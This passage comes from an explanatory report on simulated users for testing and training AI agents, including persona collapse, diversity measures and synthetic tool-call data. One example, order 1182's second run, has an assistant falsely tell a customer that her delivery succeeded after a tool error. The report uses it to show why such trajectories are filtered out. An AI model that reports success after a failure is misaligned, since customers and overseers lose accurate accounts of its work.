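The team then used the suite to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions, and none was best on all three measures. Phan and colleagues' model came last overall, despite its high score on the User-Sim Index. It received only a goal and the agent's messages, so it had less information for judging the agent's work. Even so, a good score in customer service evidently does not carry over to other kinds of task.

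### Results that need real people

Simulated users can support coarse comparisons between agents. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the simulated user that ranked the nine agents best reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from real users' reactions. Assuming no ties, it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. The simulated user with the best overall score reached 0.44, or 26 correct pairs. One judge model interpreted both the real and the simulated reactions, which may have inflated the agreement between them.

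Changing the simulated user alone can move an agent's success rate by nine points or more, so one agent's lead of a few points over another with a single simulated user is weak evidence. A large lead that persists with several simulated users is probably real. Simulated users also work well for repeatable checks, such as whether an update has broken an agent's ability to process returns.

Other conclusions need evidence from people: how often the agent will succeed after launch, how satisfied customers will be, whether it works equally well for different groups, and what usually causes it to fail. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check whether the ranking holds.

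If one agent succeeds with 80% of simulated buyers and another with 40%, the brake supplier could safely drop the second, but it could not promise that 80% of real buyers will get what they need. It could estimate the real success rate to within about ten percentage points from a hundred conversations with its own customers.

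## Diversity and coverage of simulated people and conversations

A set of simulated customers can be poor even if each customer is believable, because they may all be alike or one kind may be missing. *Diversity* is how much the members of a set differ from one another. *Coverage* is how much of the range of possible cases, including rare ones, the set contains. *Representativeness* is how closely the set's proportions match those of the real population.

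Suppose 70% of the brake supplier's real customers are patient, 20% are confused, 8% are in a hurry and 2% are angry. If the supplier generates 100 simulated customers with different jobs, ages and writing styles, but none is angry, the set is diverse but its coverage is incomplete. A set with 25 customers of each kind covers all four, but it is not representative, because 25% of the customers are angry instead of 2%. If the supplier draws 100 customers at random in the real proportions, there is still a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none is angry.

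A test suite mainly needs coverage, because testers want to find a failure even if only a rare kind of customer triggers it. A survey needs representative respondents. Too many angry customers, for example, would distort the supplier's estimate of what share of its customers would accept a price rise. A training set needs coverage and also diversity within each kind of customer. If all the angry customers write the same three sentences, a student model may learn to recognise only those sentences and miss anger expressed in other ways.

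### How measures of variety can mislead

The simplest measure of diversity counts distinct word sequences. Take the messages "where is my order", "where is my refund" and "where is my invoice". Each contains three two-word sequences, which makes nine in total, but "where is" and "is my" recur, so only five are distinct:

5 / 9 ≈ 0.56

The messages "where is my order", "has the parcel shipped" and "any news on delivery" contain nine two-word sequences, all distinct, so they score 1, the maximum. But these three customers all want the same thing, unlike the first three, who wanted different things. For this reason, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity means little until someone states which differences matter.

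Length also affects diversity scores, because longer texts tend to repeat more. When Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) told Llama 3.3 to keep its answers about as short as people's, its score for repeating long phrases across answers fell from 1.89 to 0.52 (*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*).

Another measure of diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between the items' embeddings. *SafeTalkCoach* (Tabarsi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it on simulated conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health. The crudest method in the comparison, asking a model for 15 conversations in a single prompt, scored highest at 0.41, while the paper's own system scored 0.30. But the crude method's conversations were only about five messages long and followed nearly the same course each time. The embeddings reflected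 the changes in topic but not the similarity in how the conversations unfolded.

A third approach places each persona in a space whose axes are traits, such as patience and product knowledge. Coverage is the share of that space close to at least one persona. Researchers also measure the area that the personas enclose and the average distance between them. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, warn that a few extreme personas can enclose a large area while leaving the middle empty, and that personas can be far apart on average and still leave large gaps. Adding impossible people can also increase coverage. If the axes are age and work experience, a twelve-year-old with thirty years in purchasing raises the score by filling an empty corner.

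### The collapse of 1,144 personas

Persona collapse occurs when different personas produce nearly the same behaviour. It differs from mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers to one prompt, and from model collapse, which develops over several rounds of training on model output.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, into 2,000 personas and removed 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent. Eight models then played the remaining 1,144. Each persona answered a 44-question personality questionnaire on a five-point scale, rated 131 ethical scenarios and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

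They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and computed three measures:

- *Coverage.* A program draws a ball around each real person, just large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one simulated person.
- *Clustering.* The Hopkins statistic is H = R / (R + S). R is the total distance from random points to the nearest simulated person, and S is the total distance from a sample of simulated people to their own nearest neighbours. A natural, irregular spread gives about 0.5, and tight clusters push H towards 1.
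- *Complexity.* This estimates in how many independent ways neighbouring sets of answers vary.

| Who answered | Coverage | Clustering (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
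| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model matched people on all three measures: coverage, clustering and complexity. Qwen3-4B covered 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but with half the human complexity. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her would look like the best model on clustering and complexity alone, but its varied characters resembled almost nobody in the human sample.

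The design may account for some of the clustering, because the personas had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. However, Qwen3-32B's answers still formed separate clusters when Xiao and colleagues gave it the profiles of the 2,058 real participants.

The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated them. The researchers compared personas with high and low levels of a trait using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. For Qwen3-32B, d was 13.7. The researchers note that human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5, but comparing the models with those groups overstates the exaggeration, because the groups were not selected for the trait. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4. Five of the eight models are still well above that, with values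 from 7.7 to 13.7.

Collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on the questionnaire, used the widest range of answers on the ethical scenarios. In the self-introductions, the models mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and its country 86%, but its age only 30% and its social class 23%. Simulated customers could therefore appear to come from many countries without any of them sounding poor or old.

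Training models to play personas did not undo the collapse in the two cases the study examined. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on literary characters to produce CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 to 0.56 when Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on persona data. HER-32B, which approximates the next training stage, reinforcement learning, had more complexity but coverage of only 0.38. Xiao and colleagues tested mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion weights and none from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the strongest current models might do better.

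*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports a similar effect for single decisions. It compared two ways to predict how a population would choose among a few options: asking a model directly for the percentages, and having many characters choose independently. The characters' choices collapsed onto one dominant answer in 85% of the scenarios. In a scenario about food preferences, 96% of the characters chose the same option. Asking directly gave a wider spread of choices, though not necessarily the correct one.

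### Whether a billion personas brought matching variety

Later tests do not fully support Ge and colleagues' claim that Persona Hub's personas can reach almost every perspective contained in a model. The collection has a billion personas, equal to about 13% of the world's population.

Kambhatla and colleagues compared instructions generated from Persona Hub personas with two human-written collections. The generated instructions were less varied on all five measures. They scored 2.00 on a sum of the shares of distinct word sequences of several lengths, compared with 2.33 and 2.44 for the human-written collections.

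The researchers also tested whether detail in a persona helps. They shortened 100 personas to their first clause, so that a public relations manager with a particular speciality became "a PR manager". DeepSeek-V3 answered 100 creative-writing prompts under a length limit. Its score for varied wording was 3.32 with no persona, 3.37 with the short ones and 3.38 with the full ones. Llama 3.3 gained almost nothing from either kind. People scored 3.03 on the same prompts, so a large model can vary its wording more than people do. The score does not show whether its ideas were as varied as theirs.

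More detail may even make personas less diverse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), personas moved closer together in embedding space as researchers added attributes to them. According to the paper, the cause is interference between the attributes rather than longer prompts.

When Xiao and colleagues raised the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity grew slowly and stayed far below the human values. They conclude that collections like Persona Hub and *MatrAIx* will not fix the collapse. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has had a model play a billion personas, but the trend gives little reason to expect a different result.

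*MatrAIx* reports that agents correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behaviour in 91.5% of 400 controlled trials. This is evidence that individual personas can steer a model, but in the other tests variety did not increase nearly as much as the number of personas.

### Proposed causes

One proposed cause of low diversity is people's preference for familiar text. After a model has learned to continue text, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these annotators systematically favour familiar text, and they found this bias in preference datasets. If a polite complaint and a rude one are equally good answers to a prompt, but annotators choose the polite one more often because it sounds familiar, the model will learn to write polite complaints almost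 every time.

Their remedy, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers with a probability for each. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Rare answers can appear because the model has to list alternatives, but asking for the probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used questions with many answers to compare this method with simply asking for all of them. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and a version that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Both methods show that a model can still produce varied answers after training, but their success does not prove that annotators caused the collapse.

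The other proposed cause is training towards a single assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) linked a model's default assistant persona to one direction in its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Some prompts push the model away from the assistant end of this direction, and some conversations make it drift away gradually. This is good evidence that a default character exists inside the model, but it doesn't show whether that character makes different simulated personas more alike.

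Comparing models before and after this later training would be more direct. Rios-Sialer reviews studies that found less conceptual and linguistic variety in the trained versions than in the originals. Xiao and colleagues could not make the same comparison for persona collapse, because a model without the later training does not reliably play a persona. They therefore call such training a "plausible, though unproven" contributor. The two explanations are compatible, since annotators who prefer familiar, polite text would also reward a familiar, polite character.

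### Evolving the code that writes personas

Models asked for diverse people tend to produce familiar types, so Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for code that would generate a more diverse set.

1. A model writes questionnaires on 50 subjects, including gig work in London and Viking warriors' views of Valhalla. Each has a few axes along which people might differ.
2. A candidate generator, which is a program containing prompts, creates 25 personas for a questionnaire. It first decides where each one stands on the axes, then has the model Gemma 3 27B write the full descriptions.
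3. Gemma plays each persona and answers the questions. A program scores the answers on six measures, including coverage, the largest empty gap and the distances between personas.
4. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite code, modifies successful generators, and the new versions go through the same test. The search ran for 500 iterations.

Using six measures makes it harder for a generator to succeed by exploiting a weakness in any one of them. On ten questionnaires not used in the search, the best generator covered 82% of the trait space. Personas drawn from Nemotron Personas, a dataset that follows US population statistics, covered 73%. A generator that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to maximise diversity covered 65%.

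These questionnaire results may overstate the variety in behaviour. Some of the descriptions state the trait scores, such as a trust in institutions of 0.977. A model that turns this number into "strongly agree" will score well on the questionnaire, but it may not act like a trusting person in a conversation. Paglieri and colleagues therefore had the personas argue after a car crash. Characters from the simpler methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while the evolved generator also produced characters who lost their temper. The evidence from this test is mostly examples and embedding scores, which Paglieri and colleagues describe as noisy.

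The researchers then compared 100 personas with 1,000 real responses to a personality test. The evolved personas covered 62.9% of the human range, compared with 51.5% for Nemotron Personas, and 98% of the evolved personas fell within that range. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished generator takes little compute to run.

### Planning the moves of a conversation

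Simulated people who differ from one another can still have the same conversation. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) addresses this by planning each conversation before a model writes it. In the paper's maths-tutoring data, a plan is a sequence of moves, such as the tutor asking a question or the student expressing confusion. A language model then writes one message for each move.

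The planner is a generative flow network, which builds a sequence step by step and learns to produce each complete plan with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(plan) = reward of the plan / sum of the rewards of all plans

Suppose three plans have rewards of 6, 3 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to choose the first plan every time because it has the highest reward. A flow network chooses the plans in proportion to their rewards, so 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. In the study, the reward depends on how closely a plan's overall features match those of real conversations, and on how often each move follows the previous one in the real data.

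Asthana and colleagues trained the planner on 2,500 real tutoring conversations. They compared it with a reinforcement-learning planner that used the same reward, and with a language model that wrote whole conversations from examples. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the text in all three cases. In this table, fidelity measures how well the generated conversations stay within the range of real ones. Outliers are generated conversations that are unusually far from any real one.

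| Method | Fidelity | Coverage | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real conversations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 5.0% |
| Flow network | 0.87 | 0.57 | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
| Language model alone | 0.44 | 0.09 | 23.3% |

Reinforcement learning produced believable plans, but mostly of one kind. The flow network covered much more of the real range but also produced more outliers. However, the researchers computed many of these features from the planned moves and did not check whether the written messages followed the plan. If a plan calls for a confused student and the model writes one who understands everything, the conversation still counts as covering confusion.

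Testing on real conversations avoids part of this problem. The researchers trained classifiers on each generated set to predict whether a student's confusion was resolved. On a scale from 0 to 1, classifiers trained on the flow network's data scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the language model's data, 0.29 for the reinforcement-learning data and 0.79 for real data. But in predicting whether a conversation would drift off topic, the flow network's data scored only 0.50, close to the 0.48 from always guessing the more common outcome and far below the 0.89 from real data. The additional coverage evidently lacked useful examples of some rare events.

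### Varying the scenario first

SafeTalkCoach adds variety at three levels, the first of which is the scenario. Tabarsi and colleagues had a model write 425 situations in four categories, including major life events and social media, and took another 74 from parents' posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Fixing the situations in advance prevents the model from reusing the same few, much as a topic tree limited near-duplicates in EnterpriseRAG-Bench.

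The second level is the agents' behaviour. The simulated parent plans each conversation, and the teenager has an engagement score that rises when the parent shows care and falls after hostile language. A program adds random variation to this score and gives each teenager a different maximum, so some never open up. At the third level, verbalized sampling provides alternative scenarios and plans. The system produced 1,495 conversations.

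A judge model compared the variety of SafeTalkCoach's conversations with that of conversations from five other methods. SafeTalkCoach won 87% to 100% of the comparisons with the three weakest methods. It tied with DiaSynth and lost to another family simulation, which won 60% of their comparisons, while SafeTalkCoach won 27%. Tabarsi and colleagues attribute this loss to the other system's long, lecture-like parental turns, which averaged 140 words and contained more strategies but were less natural. The percentages suggest only about 15 comparisons per method, and there were no real conversations to compare with.

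In tests that removed one component at a time, the full system beat a version without scenarios in 83% of comparisons and lost 8%. It beat a version without the parent's planning in only 50% and lost 17%. For the brake supplier, this suggests listing situations, such as a wrong part, a double charge or a third late delivery, before writing longer personas.

### Variety or accuracy

Pushing for variety can produce unrealistic simulated people. MiniMax-M2-Her shows this for behaviour, and the 856 personas that Xiao and colleagues discarded show how often random combinations of attributes fail to form a realistic person. A tester who kept such simulated people could spend weeks preparing an agent for kinds of customers that don't exist.

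Matching simulated people to a real population is also difficult. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a sampler that draws attributes such as age, education, occupation and income in the combinations found in census data. A language model then adds the rest. The resulting people are representative only for the attributes in the census, which don't include patience with a chat agent. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that real population data is fragmented, so nobody can reconstruct complete profiles of people from it. Even a representative set can include too few people of a rare type. If 2% of customers are angry, a set of 100 would contain two, which is too few to show how well an agent handles anger.

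Paglieri and colleagues argue that coverage should come first, because anyone who has the full range can later resample it to match a particular population. Weighting cannot restore a type that is absent. They also report that their generator matched the distribution of real personality scores better than Nemotron Personas did. That comparison used data from online personality tests, whose takers may differ from the general population, so it does not show which method would be better for a survey.

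For testing, the supplier can create equal numbers of each kind of customer and apply the real proportions afterwards. Suppose its agent succeeds with 90% of patient customers, 70% of confused ones, 80% of those in a hurry and 30% of angry ones. The plain average over equal groups is 67.5%, but the expected rate among real customers is:

0.70 × 90% + 0.20 × 70% + 0.08 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 84%

The 84% is an estimate of ordinary performance, and the 30% is useful for finding what needs fixing. The supplier can take the proportions from its own chat records, but it should also read some of the simulated angry conversations before trusting the result. If those customers thank the agent and wait patiently, the 30% is probably too high, and weighting will not correct it.

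## Training models to imitate simulated conversations

When an agent handles a simulated user's request correctly, a developer can fine-tune another model on the conversation. Such examples are hard to get elsewhere because company logs are private and public text contains few records of anyone operating an order system through tool calls. In *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) estimate that human annotators write 10 to 40 examples an hour, most of which fail a quality review.

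### From tools to training examples

Most systems follow roughly the same steps.

1. Developers collect descriptions of real tools or have a model invent new ones. A description lists the tool's inputs, outputs and error messages.
2. A model writes a task that requires some of these tools, along with a way to check the outcome, such as the correct final state of a database.
3. A simulated user makes the request and the teacher model plays the assistant. A program or another model, the tool simulator, returns the result of each tool call.
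4. A *verifier*, which can be a program, a test or a judge model, rejects the trajectories that fail the check.
5. The student trains on the rest. Usually it learns to produce only the assistant's outputs, and the user's messages and tool results serve as input.

In *APIGen-MT* (2025), Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues start with a *blueprint*, which contains the task and the correct tool calls, and generate the conversation afterwards. When a model writes a whole tool-use conversation at once, they explain, one wrong step can ruin everything after it, and every message depends on the results of earlier calls. A committee of models reviews the blueprint and returns it for improvement. A simulated user and an assistant then turn it into a conversation, which can take many forms without changing the right answer.

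### A part delivery for order 1182

Suppose the brake supplier wants to train a small model to answer its customers. It has two tools, `get_order` and `split_delivery`, and its policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation before changing an order. A blueprint might look like this:

`{"order": 1182, "goal": "100 of the 400 sets by 4 March", "in_warehouse": 150, "calls": ["get_order(1182)", "split_delivery(1182, 100, 4 March)"], "final_state": {"4 March": 100, "6 March": 300}}`

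The simulated Marta receives the goal and the order number, but not the stock figure or the correct calls. In the first run, she asks whether some of her brakes could come sooner. The assistant asks for the order number, looks it up, offers 100 sets on 4 March, waits for her approval and splits the delivery. The database matches the blueprint, so the verifier accepts the trajectory. Each of the assistant's five outputs, including its closing message, becomes a training sample together with everything that came before it.

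In the second run, the assistant tries to send 200 sets early. The tool returns an error because the warehouse has only 150, but the assistant tells Marta that her brakes are on their way, and she thanks it. A judge that read only the messages might approve the run, but the database still shows 400 sets for 6 March, so the verifier rejects the trajectory. A student model trained on this trajectory would learn to report success after an error.

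In a third run, the assistant looks up order 1128 by mistake, gets an error, corrects the number and completes the task. The final state is right, but the student should not learn to make the mistake. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) handle such cases in *ToolMind Technical Report* by filtering twice. One judge accepts or rejects the whole trajectory, then another grades each assistant output. A rejected output stays in the conversation as context, but the student does not train on it, so the student can learn the correction without learning the mistake.

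Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on several versions of their data. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model writes the right tool calls.

| Training data | τ-bench | τ²-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 34.6 | 42.2 |
| Simulated, whole-trajectory filter only | 35.3 | 41.7 | 44.1 |
| Simulated, both filters | 42.3 | 38.9 | 46.9 |
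| Existing public datasets | 48.7 | 42.2 | 45.9 |
| Simulated (both filters) and public | 46.7 | 46.4 | 46.9 |

The paper concludes that the second filter significantly improves the model. It did so on τ-bench and BFCL, but the model scored almost three points lower on τ²-Bench with the filter than without it.

### Kimi K2 and Solar Open

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot used this method to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had a model invent over 20,000 more. To keep the invented tools varied, the model divided broad areas, such as financial trading and robot control, into specific applications and then wrote tools for each application.

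The developers combined the tools with different instructions to create thousands of agents. Each task came with a rubric that listed success criteria and expected tool use. The simulated users communicated in different ways. The tool simulator kept track of changes and deliberately returned some partial failures. A judge model compared every trajectory with its rubric, and only successful ones went into the training set of tens of thousands of examples. For programming tasks, the developers ran the code and its tests on real machines rather than trust a simulator.

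Kimi K2 scored 66.1 on τ²-Bench, among the best results for an open model at the time. Its training also included reinforcement learning, so the score does not measure how much the simulated conversations helped.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to isolating their effect. Solar Open is Upstage's Korean and English model with 102 billion weights. One simulator produced 161,608 samples of single tasks, averaging about 8,000 tokens each. These tasks ranged from one tool call with constraints to long procedures with branches and errors to recover from. Another simulator produced 177,375 samples, averaging about 17,000 tokens each, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a larger goal over an average of 3.16 turns.

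Training on this simulated data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, brought the model to 60 points on τ²-Bench, so imitation can take a model most of the way to Kimi K2's score. It is less clear how many of the 60 points came from the simulated data, because the model had already learned from trillions of tokens of other text, including worked solutions to reasoning problems.

### Where the tool results come from

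The most reliable way to get a tool result is to run the tool. But live services require access keys, limit the number of requests and change without notice, as Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthTools*. Giving a model access to a company's real data is also a security risk. Developers can write a working replica instead, as τ-bench does for its shop and airline, but a replica can be wrong too. If the supplier's replica lets any order be split but the real system refuses once the lorry is loaded, the student will learn to promise split orders that the company cannot provide.

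A second option is to have a model play the tools while a separate record keeps track of the facts. Khedar and colleagues, who work at the payments company PayPal, built a system of this kind called StateGen. Each scenario starts with a record of balances, transactions and similar facts. For every tool call, one model writes the result from the current record, and another, the state manager, updates the record:

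result = tool model (tool description, current record, call)

new record = state manager (current record, call, result)

StateGen allows a fact in the record only if it was there at the start or if a tool with permission to make changes added it. It also checks the scenarios in advance. For example, if a customer wants to dispute a charge that isn't in the record, the conversation could teach the student model to make one up.

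The state manager is the weak point because it is itself a language model. When Marta's delivery is split, it might add the 100 sets for 4 March without reducing the 400 sets for 6 March, so the record would show 500 sets for her. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that changing several records at once may introduce such inconsistencies, and they are working on ordinary code to handle these updates.

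Khedar and colleagues' main evidence is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding tool-call hallucinations, across 49,331 conversations. This is weak evidence about the state manager, because the judge scored whether the *agent* made up calls, inputs or results. They did not compare results with and without the state manager, or calibrate the judge against human ratings. The average score for achieving the user's goal was only 5.52. They suggest training a student model on the best tenth of the conversations, but report no results from this.

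The option that takes the fewest resources is to let a model invent the tool results with no separate record. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Simia. A single call to an OpenAI model, either GPT-5 or o4-mini, writes the entire trajectory, including the user's messages, the assistant's reasoning and the tool results. The prompt contains the tool descriptions, the policy and one existing trajectory as an example. A program then repairs badly formatted tool calls and discards trajectories that use tools that don't exist.

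Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 trajectories from APIGen-MT into 90,000. Qwen3-8B averaged 23.8 on the shop and airline tasks of τ²-Bench before this training, 35.7 after training on the original 5,000 and 49.3 after training on the 90,000. In a comparison using equal amounts of each kind of data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better on τ²-Bench when trained on the new trajectories than on the originals, and about equally well on two other benchmarks.

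Invented tool results do so little harm partly because the student learns to produce only the assistant's outputs. If a tool returns a made-up date of birth and the assistant reports it accurately, the student still sees the right behaviour. The comparison also favoured Simia. APIGen-MT appeared months before GPT-5, so part of the improvement may come from a better teacher. The original trajectories closely resembled the shop and airline tests, so the model always had a realistic example to copy. A company with an unusual ordering system and no existing trajectories would have a harder time.

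Contradictions are more damaging than made-up details. In ToolMind, the prompt for the model that plays the tools contains the function's description and the current call, but no record of earlier results. If the supplier used this method, the assistant could look up the brake sets twice and get 150, then 90. A student trained on many such conversations may learn to ignore contradictions. The prompt also includes an instruction to imitate a computer that operates without errors, so the student's training data will contain few outages.

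### Whether the skills carry over to real interfaces

SynthTools is the largest of these collections of invented tools, with 73,883 tools in 100 fields and 79,925 tasks. A program checks the format of each call, and a language model checks its meaning and writes the result. The researchers tested this simulator on 161 calls to tools that have working code, taken from another test set. It matched the code 151 times, or 94%. If errors were independent and equally common in ordinary use, all eight results in an eight-call task would be correct about 61% of the time (0.94⁸ ≈ 0.61). However, many of the test calls contained deliberate mistakes, so the simulator may be more accurate on ordinary calls.

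Castellani and colleagues then trained three small Qwen3 models on trajectories from these tasks. In BFCL's "live" category, which they describe as a test against real, functioning interfaces, the models' scores rose from 9.8% to 20.5%, from 39.3% to 40.9% and from 43.2% to 53.8%. On API-Bank, which includes working versions of 73 common tools, scores rose by between 5 and 8 points. The researchers conclude that skills learned on invented tools may transfer to some real ones.

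Yang and colleagues' table of BFCL results labels the live category "AST", for abstract syntax tree. This kind of scoring breaks down the written call and compares it with an expected one, without running it. The gains therefore show that the models got better at writing calls for interfaces they had not seen, but not that they can handle what a real service sends back. The three models had also not yet been trained as assistants, so some of the improvement may come from learning the general format of a tool call.

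Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their two Qwen3 models could already call tools, and training on ToolMind hardly changed their scores on BFCL's live tasks (80.8 to 81.4 for one model, 80.9 to 80.8 for the other). But the models improved by about seven points on the longer, multi-turn tasks.

Gains on one kind of task may not extend to another. Training on ToolMind raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43.9 to 59.7 on the shop tasks of τ²-Bench, but only from 28.1 to 31.6 on the telecom tasks, in which the customer operates a phone. The larger Qwen3-14B got slightly worse at the telecom tasks. The public part of ToolMind included 12,882 samples from τ-bench's own training tasks and 25,109 from APIGen-MT, all of which resemble the shop and airline tasks much more than the telecom tasks.

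*Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) compares five synthetic datasets used to train the same Llama model. All five raised the model's score on τ-bench's shop tasks, from 6.1 to between 10.4 and 25.2, but lowered its score on the airline tasks, from 26.0 to between 10.0 and 23.0. The brake supplier should therefore test a trained student model on its own ordering system before assuming that training has improved tool use in general.

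### Longer conversations without a simulated user

Multi-turn data for ordinary chat without tools can be made more cheaply. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) start with a single real request and have GPT-4.1 write one to seven other user messages from it. These are either related questions or rewordings, as if the user were dissatisfied with an answer. GPT-4.1 writes each message independently, without seeing the replies. A program then places the messages before the original request, and a teacher model fills in the answers. Because no simulated user reacts to the answers, the conversation cannot drift away from its subject.

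The usual alternative is *self-talk*, in which a model also plays the user and responds to the assistant's answers. Graf and colleagues had the simulated user change earlier instructions, ask for clarification or build on something the assistant had written. They then trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on either 10,000 of their own conversations or 10,000 from a mixture of both kinds.

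To measure how a conversation affects answer quality, GPT-4.1 compared the model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's answer to the request alone. A win rate below 50% for the end-of-conversation answers means the conversations made them worse. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Additional training data | Win rate | IFEval | MMLU |
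|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| 10,000 TurnWise | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| 10,000 TurnWise and self-talk | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| 20,000 TurnWise and self-talk | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |

Both kinds of data helped the model in longer conversations but lowered its scores on the other two tests. These losses mostly disappeared when the researchers used the conversations for preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

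Graf and colleagues conclude that their data is stronger than self-talk, but it leads by only one point on this measure, and they did not test self-talk alone. The test also has the same structure as their training data, with independent, related questions leading up to a final request, so it probably favours their method. GPT-4.1 both wrote some of the training answers and judged the results.

For the brake supplier, messages written in advance would be a poor substitute for a simulated customer, who can say "no, the other order" after the assistant picks the wrong one, or give the approval the assistant needs before it splits a delivery.

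### What a verifier misses

Verification means checking an output against a stated criterion. A verifier that compares databases can remove every conversation that leads to the wrong delivery date, but it keeps any that leads to the right one, however it is worded. This includes conversations in which the simulated customer discloses everything at once or is too polite. A student model trained on these conversations learns to expect such customers, although it does not learn to write like them.

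The way requests are written can affect the student's performance. A user can spell out every step, such as checking a film's showtimes and then booking a ticket, or just ask for the ticket and leave the assistant to work out that it needs the showtimes first. To produce the second kind of request, Crouse and colleagues generate the tool calls first, then have a model write a request that leaves some of them out. A student trained on 2,000 examples with these requests scored 28.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 24.5% when the requests mentioned every step. A judge model had filtered both datasets, but this did not prevent the gap.

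Judges can also miss errors that a different kind of check would catch. Crouse and colleagues have a model work out the tool calls again from the finished request, and they discard the example if the new calls differ too much from the originals. Without this step, the score fell to 25.4%, even though the judge was still filtering the data.

Unrealistic combinations of requests can also get through. ToolMind builds tasks by chaining together functions whose inputs and outputs seem to match. In one published example, a warehouse manager asks where the stock is, how much of a product is available, and whether a computer's network address is safe. The prompt told the model to avoid an "awkward patchwork of several unrelated tasks".

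Filtering cannot add a kind of request that nobody generated, and it can make rare cases rarer. Suppose the supplier generates 500 easy tasks, which the teacher solves 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it solves 20% of the time. A perfect verifier keeps 450 easy trajectories and 100 hard ones, so the share of hard tasks falls from 50% to 18%. The supplier can counter this by running the hard tasks several times, but tasks the teacher never solves will still disappear.

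When the verifier is a language model, it may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. For this reason, Khedar and colleagues recommend choosing a judge from a different model family than the agent, although they did not measure the effect. If the supplier's judge scores long, polite answers higher because they resemble its own, filtering will make the training data longer and more polite, whether or not customers like such answers. Having a few people grade a sample of accepted and rejected conversations would reveal this bias.

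### Restrictions on using a model's output

Developers cannot always use the strongest model as a teacher. Crouse and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using their models' output to build other models. Cost and data security can also rule out commercial teachers. The researchers instead used GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Their best student scored 35.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 40.3% for a student of the same size taught by GPT-4o. The two methods differ in other ways, but the researchers suspect that the weaker teacher explains part of the gap.

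Upstage made a similar choice for Solar Open's initial training text, using only open models to generate the synthetic part in order to comply with licences. The brake supplier would need to read the terms of any model it uses as a teacher and find out which models generated any public dataset it adds. For example, Simia's trajectories are free to download, but GPT-5 and o4-mini generated them.

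## Reinforcement learning with simulated users

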